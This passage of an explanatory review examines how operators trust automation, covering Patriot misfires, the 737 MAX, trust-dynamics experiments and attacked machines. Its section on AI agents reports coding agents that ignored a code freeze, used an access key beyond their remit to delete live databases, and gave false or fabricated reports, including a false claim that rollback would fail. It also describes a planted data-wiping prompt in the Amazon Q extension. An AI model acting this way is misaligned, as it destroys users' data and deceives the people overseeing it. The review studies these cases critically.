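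Hawley thinks that the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what the order would do. This is a mode error, a form of misunderstanding. It was easy to make because commanders had been using the launcher setting as a safety catch, so an order that sounded like preparation now released the weapon. Hawley adds that the automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence a decision.

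The Army's board of inquiry judged the director more harshly and recommended a reprimand for not stopping the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Razin and Alexander agree with the board that there was time in both shootings to examine the tracks and call off or destroy the interceptors. But they agree with Hawley that nobody did so because the Army had taught operators to trust the system rather than question it.

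The sources disagree about how much the crews did themselves. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Hawley writes that the batteries involved in the F-18 shootdown were in automatic mode, and his account implies the same for the Tornado. The difference matters for training because confirming a false target on the system's advice is a different mistake from failing to stop an automatic launch.

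Whichever is right, the case against the Army as an organisation is stronger than the case against one officer. Hawley had warned of trouble in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a specialist on the investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Kahn and colleagues summarise a 2005 review in which the Defense Science Board found a series of human and machine failures and criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software. The Army has since added oversight of launch decisions and taught crews to question the system's identifications, although Hawley still considered their training too short in 2017.

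### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, and in both, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to help prevent stalls, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure that angle, so a fault in that sensor could set it off. Shepardson (2019) reported that Boeing revised the software after the crashes to require data from both of the aircraft's angle sensors.

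Drivers and missile crews knew that the automation was there, but Boeing had not told 737 MAX pilots about MCAS before the Lion Air crash. FLYING, an aviation magazine, explains that Boeing left out specific training because it assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the part of the tail that helps set the nose angle moves without a command. Pilots already had a procedure for that fault. The Lion Air crash made MCAS public before the Ethiopian crash, so not knowing that MCAS existed explains the first crash better than the second.

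The assumption about runaway trim proved wrong in practice. *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019) reports that alarms shook, clacked and lit up in the Ethiopian cockpit while the nose went down. Aerospace America quotes the NTSB's finding in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that the combined alerts did not prompt the pilots to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to an MCAS failure with all the resulting alerts going off at once.

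According to Koenig and Krisher's *Safety board*, Boeing held that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow the long-standing procedure. This position has some merit, because the procedure existed and the crew of a third flight with an MCAS malfunction narrowly avoided a crash. But Kahn and colleagues quote the NTSB's finding that the pilots' responses differed across all three flights and did not match Boeing's assumptions on any of them. This suggests that the problem was more likely Boeing's assumptions than the pilots. The NTSB left judgement of the pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations.

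Kahn and colleagues present the 737 MAX as a case of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The term does not fit the Lion Air crew well, because they had never heard of the software and so could not have relied on it too much. They relied on the aircraft to behave like the 737s they knew. Boeing made the more consequential mistake, because its engineers had a wrong mental model of the pilots.

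This case is therefore best described as a design defect, which concealment made worse. The Democratic majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, the US aviation regulator (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the staff's finding that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots.

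### AI agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes software from descriptions in ordinary language. After nine days, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and expected the agent to obey it. SaaStr's account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. Lemkin's team had not imagined that the app's test and live versions shared one database, which the agent could write to. Replit also had no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent could ignore the warnings.

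The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data with Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state. That was false, and Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. So the agent may simply have lacked correct information, although SaaStr described its answer as a lie.

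Lemkin kept using the agent after he had begun to distrust it. TechTarget quotes a post from the eighth day of the project in which he complained that it had been "lying and being deceptive all day", covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He still believed at first what it told him about the database, though he later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

The Stack, a technology news site, came close to calling this negligence. It pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide said rollback covered database changes, and asked whether anyone should use an agent on a serious project without a separate test environment. It also noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, which makes his account of the freeze hard to check. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He announced that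 Replit would automatically separate test and live databases and build a mode for planning without touching the code, and NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund. Separate databases would have protected the data whatever Lemkin believed, so the deletion is better described as a design defect than as a misunderstanding. The misunderstanding came afterward, when Lemkin nearly gave up on data he could restore.

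Both the customer and a supplier published detailed accounts of a case from April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes what happened to his company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

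Crane had believed that the key could only manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent did not follow the written safety rules that Crane had expected to restrain it, and the deletion also removed from view the backups that Crane had expected to survive. The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

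Railway later recovered all the data. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputed Crane's claim that every Railway key had full powers. He wrote that narrower keys existed, but conceded that the process for creating a key did not make the choice obvious. He said that customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, whereas a deletion sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions sent by programs.

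Some Railway customers blamed Crane. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a user called sungkhum asked about better protection, and someone replied that people would be fine if they did not leave a key in a random file. That is partly fair, but Crane says he would never have stored the key there if he had known what it could do. His mistakes were mostly about the key and the backups rather than the AI model. What a software agent can do depends on everything connected to it, so its operator needs to understand those things too. The 48-hour delay would have greatly reduced the damage from all three of Crane's mistaken beliefs, which again suggests that the design was partly at fault.

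When questioned, both agents wrote messages that read like confessions. Replit's agent said it had panicked. The agent at PocketOS listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A language model can generate a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it matches what caused the deletion, though Crane treats the PocketOS message as testimony. Replit's agent had sounded just as sure when it wrongly said that rollback would fail. Activity logs are better evidence because they record the commands an agent ran.

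The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes another such loss, in which Anthropic's Claude Code deleted live systems and backups belonging to Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, during a server move. The OECD's machine-written summary attributes the loss to both overreliance and insufficient safeguards, which are two of the rival explanations.

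### How often the same use ended safely

Each of these accounts starts with a harm and traces its causes. This helps explain how a failure happened, but it is a poor way to judge how risky the operator's behaviour was, because investigators don't examine the trips on which distracted drivers get home safely.

Crash files alone cannot show whether inattention is associated with a higher risk of crashing on Autopilot. Suppose drivers were not watching the road in 80 out of 100 Autopilot crashes. If drivers are also inattentive for 80% of all their Autopilot miles, inattention is not associated with any extra risk. If they are inattentive for only 20% of those miles, the crash rate per mile is 16 times as high when they are not watching (80/20 divided by 20/80).

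NHTSA's totals work out to one relevant crash for about every 4,350 cars. This ratio is not enough to determine whether driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it, because it leaves out how far people drove with the system on, how many crashes went unreported and how many Autopilot may have prevented. NHTSA could still identify a defect without those figures because it had found crashes that better controls might have avoided.

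For Patriot, some of the missing figures exist, but the error rate differs greatly depending on whether it is measured per engagement or per friendly mission. Hawley counts 11 engagements in the 2003 war, two of which hit friendly aircraft, so 18% of engagements were against the wrong target. But friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions, so Patriot shot down at most about one aircraft per 10,000 missions. The second rate might reassure a pilot, but an operator deciding whether to let a launch go ahead needs the first, because it covers only cases where the system has already picked a target. Neither rate is precise, because there were only two errors.

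No comparable count exists for coding agents. Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours with Replit's agent, and many other people have presumably given agents similar access, lost nothing, and had little reason to write about it. Companies that lose data may prefer to keep quiet, so the published cases could make such losses look more or less common than they are.

Case reports are also weak evidence of what operators believed beforehand, because most people describe their beliefs only after they know the outcome, and they may have reasons to shift the blame. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his account, and Railway was defending a product it sells. Lemkin's daily posts are better evidence of what he believed, because he wrote some before he knew the database was gone.

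## How much trust does a failure cost, and does it return?

Crane described what he had believed about his access key only after he had lost his data. Experimenters can avoid relying on hindsight by asking people how much they trust a machine before it fails, just after it fails, and once it is working again. They usually plan ordinary faults, so participants have no reason to suspect an attacker.

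John Lee and Neville Moray published the classic experiment of this kind in 1992. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes how participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. Over 60 trials, trust rose mildly while a pump worked reliably and dropped sharply after trials 26 and 40. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports that brief and continuing faults both affected trust over several trials.

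Lee and Moray fitted an equation to their participants' ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce. With its coefficients multiplied out, it is:

T = 0.570 T′ − 0.740 F + 0.296 F′ + 0.062 P − 0.013 P′

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, and P is the plant's performance as a percentage of its best. F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 (the pump is 15% off the operator's setting) to 4 (35% off), with 0 for no fault. Marked letters are values from the previous trial. Moray told Raeth and Reising that including trials further back did not improve the fit, so in this equation older events affect trust only through its value on the previous trial.

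Suppose the plant runs steadily at 80% with no faults, which gives a trust of 9.1. On one trial a pump is 20% off its setting (F = 2) and performance falls to 60%. Trust drops to 6.4. If everything then works normally, trust rises to 8.4, 8.7 and 8.9 over the next three trials. Most of the lost trust returns after one normal trial, and the rest returns slowly. But these were moderate faults in a simulated dairy, and operators could take over by hand.

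### The price of a first failure

In experiments with robots and vehicles, trust also rose when people saw a machine work and fell when they saw it fail. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people who had only read a short document about a construction robot gave it an average trust score of 65.3. The score rose to 76.5 after the robot delivered materials successfully and fell to 57.0 after a failure, so the failure removed more trust than the success had added. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* found the same pattern with signals that an automated vehicle displays to pedestrians. Average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 while the signals worked, then fell to 4.04 after they malfunctioned.

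The drop was smaller in *When Robots Say No* (2025), where trust fell from 70.59 to 64.24 in a group that received no explanation for the robot's behaviour. Repeated failures can reduce trust far more, as with the imaginary cat feeder, where trust fell by over half in three days of failures. These studies used different questions and scales, so there is no standard figure for how much trust is lost after a failure.

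Roesler (2023), in *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, tested whether the loss of trust depends on whether the failure makes sense to the person watching. The study used 51 people and an industrial robot arm. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The robot pointed to each move and the participant made it, checking the robot against a printed solution and pressing an emergency button if the robot went wrong.

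The robot made no mistakes in the first block of three puzzles and one mistake in the second block. Some participants saw a comprehensible mistake, in which the robot pointed to the wrong place but the move was legal. Others saw an incomprehensible mistake, in which the robot told them to put a larger disk on a smaller one, which anyone who knew the rules could see was wrong.

Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 84.75 to 64.31, and perceived reliability fell from 93.51 to 66.16. Neither drop depended significantly on the kind of mistake. The kind of mistake did affect the score for the robot's purpose, which covers its apparent motives and intentions. On a four-point scale, purpose averaged 3.38 after the comprehensible mistake and 3.05 after the incomprehensible one. Incomprehensible mistakes may therefore damage a different part of trust than comprehensible ones do, and an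 attack should also threaten purpose most.

This is only a hint, because participants did not rate one mistake as significantly more understandable than the other, so the experiment may not have compared what it set out to compare. Roesler also recruited fewer people than planned, so the experiment could have missed a real difference in overall trust.

The robot's perceived reliability fell by more than 27 points after one mistake, even though it had given 45 correct instructions in the first block alone, 15 for each four-disk puzzle. If participants treated the score as the percentage of instructions the robot would get right, they overreacted badly. But they may have meant something looser, such as how comfortable they would be without the printed solution.

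### Why expecting perfection makes the fall steeper

One explanation for such steep falls is that people expect machines to be almost perfect. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) calls this the perfect automation schema, in which people assume that automation does not make mistakes, trust it too much, and lose that trust quickly when it makes one. The paper mentions a pilot who thought that a single mistake by an automated system would probably lead pilots to switch it off and lose whatever benefit it had brought. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023) reviews research suggesting that people do not hold human partners to this standard. Where people expect a lot of a machine, its error reduces their trust more than a person's error would.

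Suppose two operators share a bridge drone that fails on one flight in ten. The first operator knows this, while the second believes the drone never fails. When a flight goes wrong, the first operator learns very little, because some failures were expected. The second learns that the drone can fail, but not whether it fails once in a hundred flights or every other flight. The second operator therefore has more reason to lose trust after the same failure.

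Arithmetic also partly explains why high trust falls sharply after a failure. Under Bayes' rule, if someone's estimate of a system's success rate rests on nine earlier results, one failure should lower that estimate by a tenth. An estimate of 95% should therefore drop by 9.5 percentage points, and an estimate of 60% by only 6. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found signs of this pattern when people watched a robot clear a table. The more they trusted the robot, the more trust they seemed to lose after a failure and the less they seemed to gain after a success.

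So a large drop in trust is not necessarily unreasonable. The second operator's trust needed to fall from 100% to 90%, but a fall to 50% would replace misuse with disuse.

### A model of loss and recovery

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turn these ideas into a simple running tally. Each person has two numbers, a for good experience and b for bad, and their trust is:

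trust = a / (a + b)

A success adds a fixed amount to a, and a failure adds a fixed amount to b. These amounts and the starting values of a and b differ from person to person. For most people in Guo and Yang's data, a failure added more than a success did.

In an invented example, an operator's trust is a/(a + b), with a starting at 9 and b at 1, so trust starts at 0.9. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 5 to b. One failure lowers trust to 9/15, or 0.6. It then takes 45 successes to return to 0.9, since (9 + 45)/(15 + 45) = 0.9. If the failure had added only 1 to b, trust would have fallen to 0.82 and recovered after 9 successes.

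An operator with ten times as much experience, a = 90 and b = 10, also starts with a trust of 0.9. The same failure lowers this operator's trust only to 0.86, but recovery still takes 45 successes, because at a trust of 0.9, 45 points of good experience are needed to balance every 5 points of bad experience.

The model also implies that trust can settle at the wrong level. If a drone works on 90% of flights, and failures count five times as much as successes, trust eventually approaches 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 5), or about 0.64. The drone would have to succeed on nearly 98% of flights to keep trust at 0.9 in the long run. If trust is meant to estimate how often the drone works, this operator's estimate will always be too low.

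There may be a good reason to give failures extra weight when deciding whether to use a machine. In the assembly-line game, a wrong recommendation lost four times as much as a right one earned. A larger loss justifies demanding a higher success rate before relying on the machine, but it doesn't make the machine fail more often. Someone who also lowers their estimate of the machine's success rate because failures are so harmful is counting the same loss twice.

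Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials. The drones flagged possible threats in images with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability, and participants rated their trust after every trial. Guo and Yang gave the model each participant's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, and it predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and Moray's approach had a typical error of 0.101, though Guo and Yang had adapted it to use only the drones' performance.

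Averages can obscure large differences between people. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three groups. Most updated their trust roughly as the model predicts, some had trust that fluctuated too much for the model to predict, and a few reported very low trust almost throughout. It makes little sense to measure how much trust a failure destroys in the last group, because they had hardly any to lose.

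Another limit of the model is that it treats the machine's ability as fixed, so a failure from before a software fix counts as heavily as one from after it. It also does not distinguish between fog and clear air, so a failure in fog lowers trust in clear air too.

### When the failure happens

In Guo and Yang's model, the order of successes and failures affects trust along the way but not at the end. An operator who starts at 0.9 and flies 20 times with one failure ends at 0.82 whether the first or the last flight fails. If the first fails, trust drops to 0.60 before recovering. If the last fails, trust climbs to 0.97 before dropping. A questionnaire at the end would give the same score in both cases, although an operator whose first flight failed would have trusted the drone much less for most of the flights.

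*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai et al., 2013) had participants work with a robot that could drive itself and report changes in their trust both during the run and afterwards. The researchers made the robot's reliability drop at different times. Early drops reduced trust, but the usual questionnaire at the end of the run did not show the loss. Trust was also slow to follow changes in the robot. Studies that ask about trust only once, at the end, may therefore miss an early period in which people were ready to give up on the robot.

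The effect of early failures on trust doesn't always fade, however. Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust declined in a group whose system improved from 50% to 100% reliability, but rose in a group whose system improved from 70% to 100%. Perhaps a very bad start makes people stop paying attention to later improvement, or convinces them that the machine is useless. Either would hurt a company that releases a poor product and plans to fix it later, because people who tried the first version might not notice the fix.

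### How trust comes back without help

Other studies suggest that trust often recovers without an apology or explanation. *How Can I Trust You?* measured trust repeatedly in 20 people during automated driving. Trust fell after the first failure. Ten seconds after the second failure ended, it was rising significantly, and it kept rising over the next measurements. This recovery was much faster than the one in the invented example, which took 45 successes, though ten seconds of smooth driving may contain many small successes.

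In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee repeated an early pasteuriser experiment with a newly programmed plant and 12 students, then ran a driving experiment and another pasteuriser study with engineering students. Trust that fell after a fault could recover once people saw the machine run without errors.

Trust can even recover while the machine keeps failing. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people rated a robot that helps with bathing three times. Their ratings of its reliability, competence and understandability fell when it began to make mistakes, then returned almost to their starting level although the mistakes continued. The researchers did not know why, but suggested that the bathing robot's errors may have seemed less serious than those of a feeding robot in the same study.

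If that is right, participants may have learned that the errors did little harm, or they may simply have got used to them. The second possibility is worrying because measured trust can rise after a failure whether or not the machine has earned it. For example, an operator who has stopped noticing a drone's near misses would also report trusting it more.

### Failures that barely register

Some experiments do not find the steep fall in trust that the perfect automation schema predicts. Jieun Lee concluded that in process control, faults and their type can have relatively little effect on trust. Whether a failure involved a critical risk seemed to matter more to people. A pump that delivers too little milk may be an annoyance, but an equally unreliable car that drifts out of its lane is a threat.

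*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 22 US Army drone operators flew an hour-long simulated mission with an aid that alerted them to possible armoured vehicles. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the other half, and all of its errors were false alarms. Average scores on two standard trust questionnaires did not differ significantly between the groups.

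The operators did notice the difference in accuracy. Those with the better aid rated it as more consistent and agreed more strongly that they would believe the system over themselves when uncertain. The study was small, with 22 people instead of the planned 34, and most participants had already worked more than 12 hours that day. Each operator used only one version of the aid, so none of them saw a good aid get worse. Because the operators had to check every alert anyway, a false alarm required little more than a look at the screen.

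*Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* reports an unexpected pattern in which trust fell after a block of trials without robot errors, rose after the robot failed, and rose again later. If trust can drop during faultless work, then in experiments that show every participant a failure and compare trust before and after, some of the drop may have another cause, such as boredom or fading novelty. Centeio Jorge and colleagues avoided this problem by having half of their 54 participants play two rounds of a game with a robot that never failed, while the other half saw it fail in the second round. Failure still lowered trust, so the effect is hard to dismiss altogether.

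The 2026 experiments by Anthis and colleagues and by Biswas and colleagues suggest that people may even react too little to errors by AI assistants. One possible reason is that few people now expect an AI assistant to be perfect, so a mistake doesn't violate their expectations. Another is that the mistakes in these experiments had minor consequences. By contrast, Roesler's participants had to press an emergency button, which may have made a misplaced disk feel more serious than it was.

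### Trusting less and relying as before

A fall in reported trust does not always change what people do. In Lee's dissertation, whether operators left the plant on automatic depended on their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant by hand. A model that combined these two factors with each operator's general leaning towards or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in their use of the automatic controllers.

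The same loss of trust can therefore have very different effects. Suppose a failure lowers three inspectors' trust in the drone from 0.9 to 0.6. The first expects to get the picture 80% of the time by climbing, and will now climb. The second expects to succeed only 50% of the time by climbing, and will keep using the drone despite trusting it less. The third expects to succeed 95% of the time by climbing, and was already doing so. An observer who recorded only whether each inspector used the drone would see a change only in the first.

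People can also rely on a machine less without switching it off. Lee found that operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it. In the game by Centeio Jorge and colleagues, a person and a robot moved boxes out of a house, and the heaviest boxes needed both of them. After the robot failed, people trusted and liked it less, and they also became less trustworthy teammates themselves. A robot that depends on human help may therefore work worse after a failure even when the fault is gone.

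Reliance can also change differently from trust as a machine improves. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* builds on work by Rittenberg and colleagues and measures people's dependence on the system directly. Its hypotheses allow that people may depend more on a system as it becomes more reliable, even if their reported trust does not recover. They would then be using the machine sensibly while still saying they disliked relying on it. Some evidence also suggests that trust is more closely linked to behaviour with machines than with people. In two simulated process-control experiments, *The dynamics of trust* found that trust affected how operators shared out tasks in the same way with human partners and automation, but the effect was weaker with human partners.

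The best-known study of reliance surviving a failure is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Robinette and colleagues. A robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room, taking half of them on a needless detour. Then a fire alarm went off, artificial smoke filled the hallway, and the robot pointed towards an exit that participants had not used before. They could have left through the door they came in by, but all 26 followed the robot, including those it had taken on a detour a few minutes earlier. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered.

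Lee and Moray's operators would probably have switched such a robot to manual, but these people followed it. They may have trusted it far too much, but the experiment measured reliance under pressure, which could have had several other causes. A detour on the way to a meeting is a mild failure and weak evidence of whether a robot can find the emergency exits. The robot also carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, and participants could reasonably suppose that nobody would put a broken one in a building. They may also have suspected that the fire was part of the experiment, in which case following the robot was harmless.

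Following a faulty robot is unsafe whatever the reason. Someone who does it out of politeness or haste ends up in the same dark room as someone who trusts the robot completely. Designers therefore can't assume that a robot's bad record will protect people in an emergency, when they have the least time to think about it.

### When distrust spreads

In the early pasteuriser work that Jieun Lee later replicated, Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust of one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component but did not spread to an independent component in the same system. An operator who had seen a pump deliver the wrong amount might also doubt its display but would still trust the rest of the plant.

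Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, found that lost trust spread much more widely. Participants in a simulated flight task kept a target in their sights while watching several gauges, each with an automated aid to warn of problems. They treated the perfectly reliable aids much like the unreliable ones, as though all the aids were a single system.

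The difference may lie in how easily people could tell the parts apart. A pump and a heater do different jobs and fail in different ways. Several warning aids on one screen do nearly the same job, and someone busy flying has little time to track how reliable each one is. This is an inference from two experiments that differed in many other ways, but it fits Lee and See's idea of specificity, trust that attaches to the right part of a system, since people can trust parts separately only if they can tell them apart.

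A failure in one part of a system should sometimes lower trust in other parts. If the bridge drone's camera fails in fog, and its obstacle alarm uses the same camera, the operator should doubt the alarm too. The operator can trust the battery gauge as much as before, because it has nothing to do with the camera. To tell these cases apart, the operator needs to know which parts share a sensor or software, and this may not be visible from outside the machine.

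Software agents make this harder still, because one language model may write the code, run it and report on the result. Some of the carry-over between jobs that Biswas and colleagues found would be sensible with such an agent. When Replit's agent filled an app with fake data, Lemkin had good reason to doubt its other reports, including what it later told him about recovering the database. He had much less reason to doubt Replit's rollback function, which was separate software and worked when he tried it.

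## Can operators tell an attacked machine from a faulty one?

Lemkin had good reason to distrust Replit's agent, but no reason to think an outsider was controlling it. In a few public cases, someone had interfered with a machine. Researchers staged two of the best-known cases, and a third became known only after a company had shipped the tampered product.

### What there was to see

In July 2015, WIRED writer Andy Greenberg was driving a Jeep Cherokee on a highway in St. Louis when the vents began to blast cold air. OODA Loop's *Hackers Remotely Kill a Jeep on the Highway* (2015) quotes his account of what happened next. The radio switched to a local hip-hop station at full volume, the control knob and power button did nothing, and the wipers came on and blurred the glass with fluid. KPBS (2015) reported that the accelerator then stopped working while the car was going 70 miles an hour. Greenberg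 knew the cause because he had let two researchers hack the car, according to PBS News Hour. A driver who had not agreed to the hack might well have blamed an electrical fault.

Within days, Fiat Chrysler announced a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles for a software fix (Matthews, 2015, *Jeep Hack*). In a letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, FCA US warned that unauthorised access could have caused "undesired vehicle behavior(s)" and a crash without warning. That description would also fit many ordinary faults.

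The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, then looked for real attacks. Its *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004* counted 30 reports of thefts or odd behaviour that owners thought hackers had caused or might have caused. Owners filed 26 of them after Greenberg's story appeared. Most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning, though three described stalled engines and one sudden acceleration. Investigators confirmed no hacking in any of them. The story probably gave owners a new explanation for familiar faults, although some reports could still have been correct.

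The drone demonstration came three years earlier, in June 2012, when University of Texas researchers tested false position signals on a drone they owned, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe in *Drone Hack* how the signals forced the drone down from an automatic hover about 60 feet up. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from drifting out of control. An operator who didn't know about the test would have seen the drone sinking for no apparent reason, and might have suspected its motor or altimeter. Shepard and colleagues write that a sophisticated attack of this kind gives no obvious sign that it is under way.

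The cause of a failure can remain disputed after the event. Iran captured a CIA drone in December 2011, and an Iranian engineer said false coordinates had brought it down. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims highly questionable, but say the incident left many questions open.

When the coding assistant Amazon Q was attacked, its operators had nothing to notice. In July 2025 an intruder added instructions for destroying data to the assistant's extension for a popular code editor. Amazon included them in an official release, so programmers who installed it were accepting an update from a trusted supplier. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates that release to 17 July and reports that people had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, counting all versions. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for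 Visual Studio Code* (2025), first published on 23 July, explains that the malicious code failed to run because of a syntax error. The intruder claimed to have made it defective on purpose, as a warning. AWS still told users to remove the affected version.

In November 2026, people suspected an attack was behind a series of outages, but nobody found one. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November, and two days later a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the US for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency had trouble the following week. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, reported that the outages set off panic buying. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported for the Associated Press that conspiracy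 theories had spread on social media, while the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

How dramatic a failure looks is a poor guide to whether anyone intended it. Microsoft blamed its failure on a hidden defect in a network fix, JPMorgan Chase on a software bug, and Apple on an internal update. The director of national intelligence said that some of the National Security Agency's systems had not come back up after staff installed security patches. The patches, meant to keep attackers out, had therefore caused a failure that looked like an attack. An anonymous source said that an attacker did breach an unclassified CIA system, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe no visible disruption from the breach.

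### What it takes to suspect an attack

Noticing a problem is only a first step towards suspecting an attack. *The construct of suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) defines suspicion as uncertainty, extra thinking and a perception of possible ill intent, all at the same time. The extra thinking includes looking for other explanations when something does not fit.

An operator whose bridge drone has sent back pictures of the wrong piece of steel is suspicious if they are considering fog, a bad update and false position data from an attacker, and have not yet settled on one. An operator who considers only fog and the update is uncertain but not suspicious. An operator who is sure that hackers did it is no longer suspicious in this sense either, because they are no longer uncertain. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar distinction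 in a questionnaire about a shop cashier who seems to give too little change. It treats thinking about how the mistake could have happened as a sign of uncertainty and mental activity, and certainty that all cashiers cheat as a sign of paranoia.

Bobko and colleagues conclude from their review of earlier research that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can trigger it. An operator whose machine has long worked reliably may therefore be slow to consider that someone has interfered with it.

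Calhoun and colleagues studied what makes people suspicious by having 261 students choose routes for a simulated military convoy with the help of a computer adviser. The training warned all of them that enemy agents might have hacked the adviser. Students were most suspicious when the adviser recommended the worst route every time. A mixture of good and bad advice produced a middling level of suspicion, although the researchers had expected it to produce the most because it leaves people most uncertain. The students' suspicion followed bad performance, which an ordinary defect would also produce, so it would not have helped much in identifying an attack.

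Students also tended to be less suspicious when they had to do extra arithmetic, work within a 15-second limit, or both. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in their suspicion scores. But an operator dealing with a failing machine is likely to be busy and may have little attention left to wonder why it is failing.

### Why a fault is easier to handle

Pilots can prepare for a hydraulic leak in a way they cannot for most attacks. When a leak occurs, as *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) describes, the crew gets an alert that hydraulic pressure is low and may get a second about the fluid level. The pilots have a procedure, and they can work out how the leak will affect the rest of the flight, such as by making the wing flaps move more slowly.

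During an attack, pilots may not know whether their instrument readings are genuine, whether any checklist applies, or whether something else is about to go wrong. Gontar and colleagues draw on earlier research in which pilots' workload depended on how clear the signs of a problem were and whether a prescribed response existed. In an attack, the signs can be unclear and there may be no prescribed response. SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes that military training has traditionally taught people to follow well-defined procedures, but attacks are so varied and rare that instructors cannot easily pair each problem with a solution.

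Gontar and colleagues also use a 2004 model by Grazioli of how people detect deception. A person notices that something does not match expectations, thinks of possible explanations, tests each one, and combines the results into a judgement. If the person does not think of an attack at the second step, even careful testing will not find it.

### Pilots and a false beacon reading

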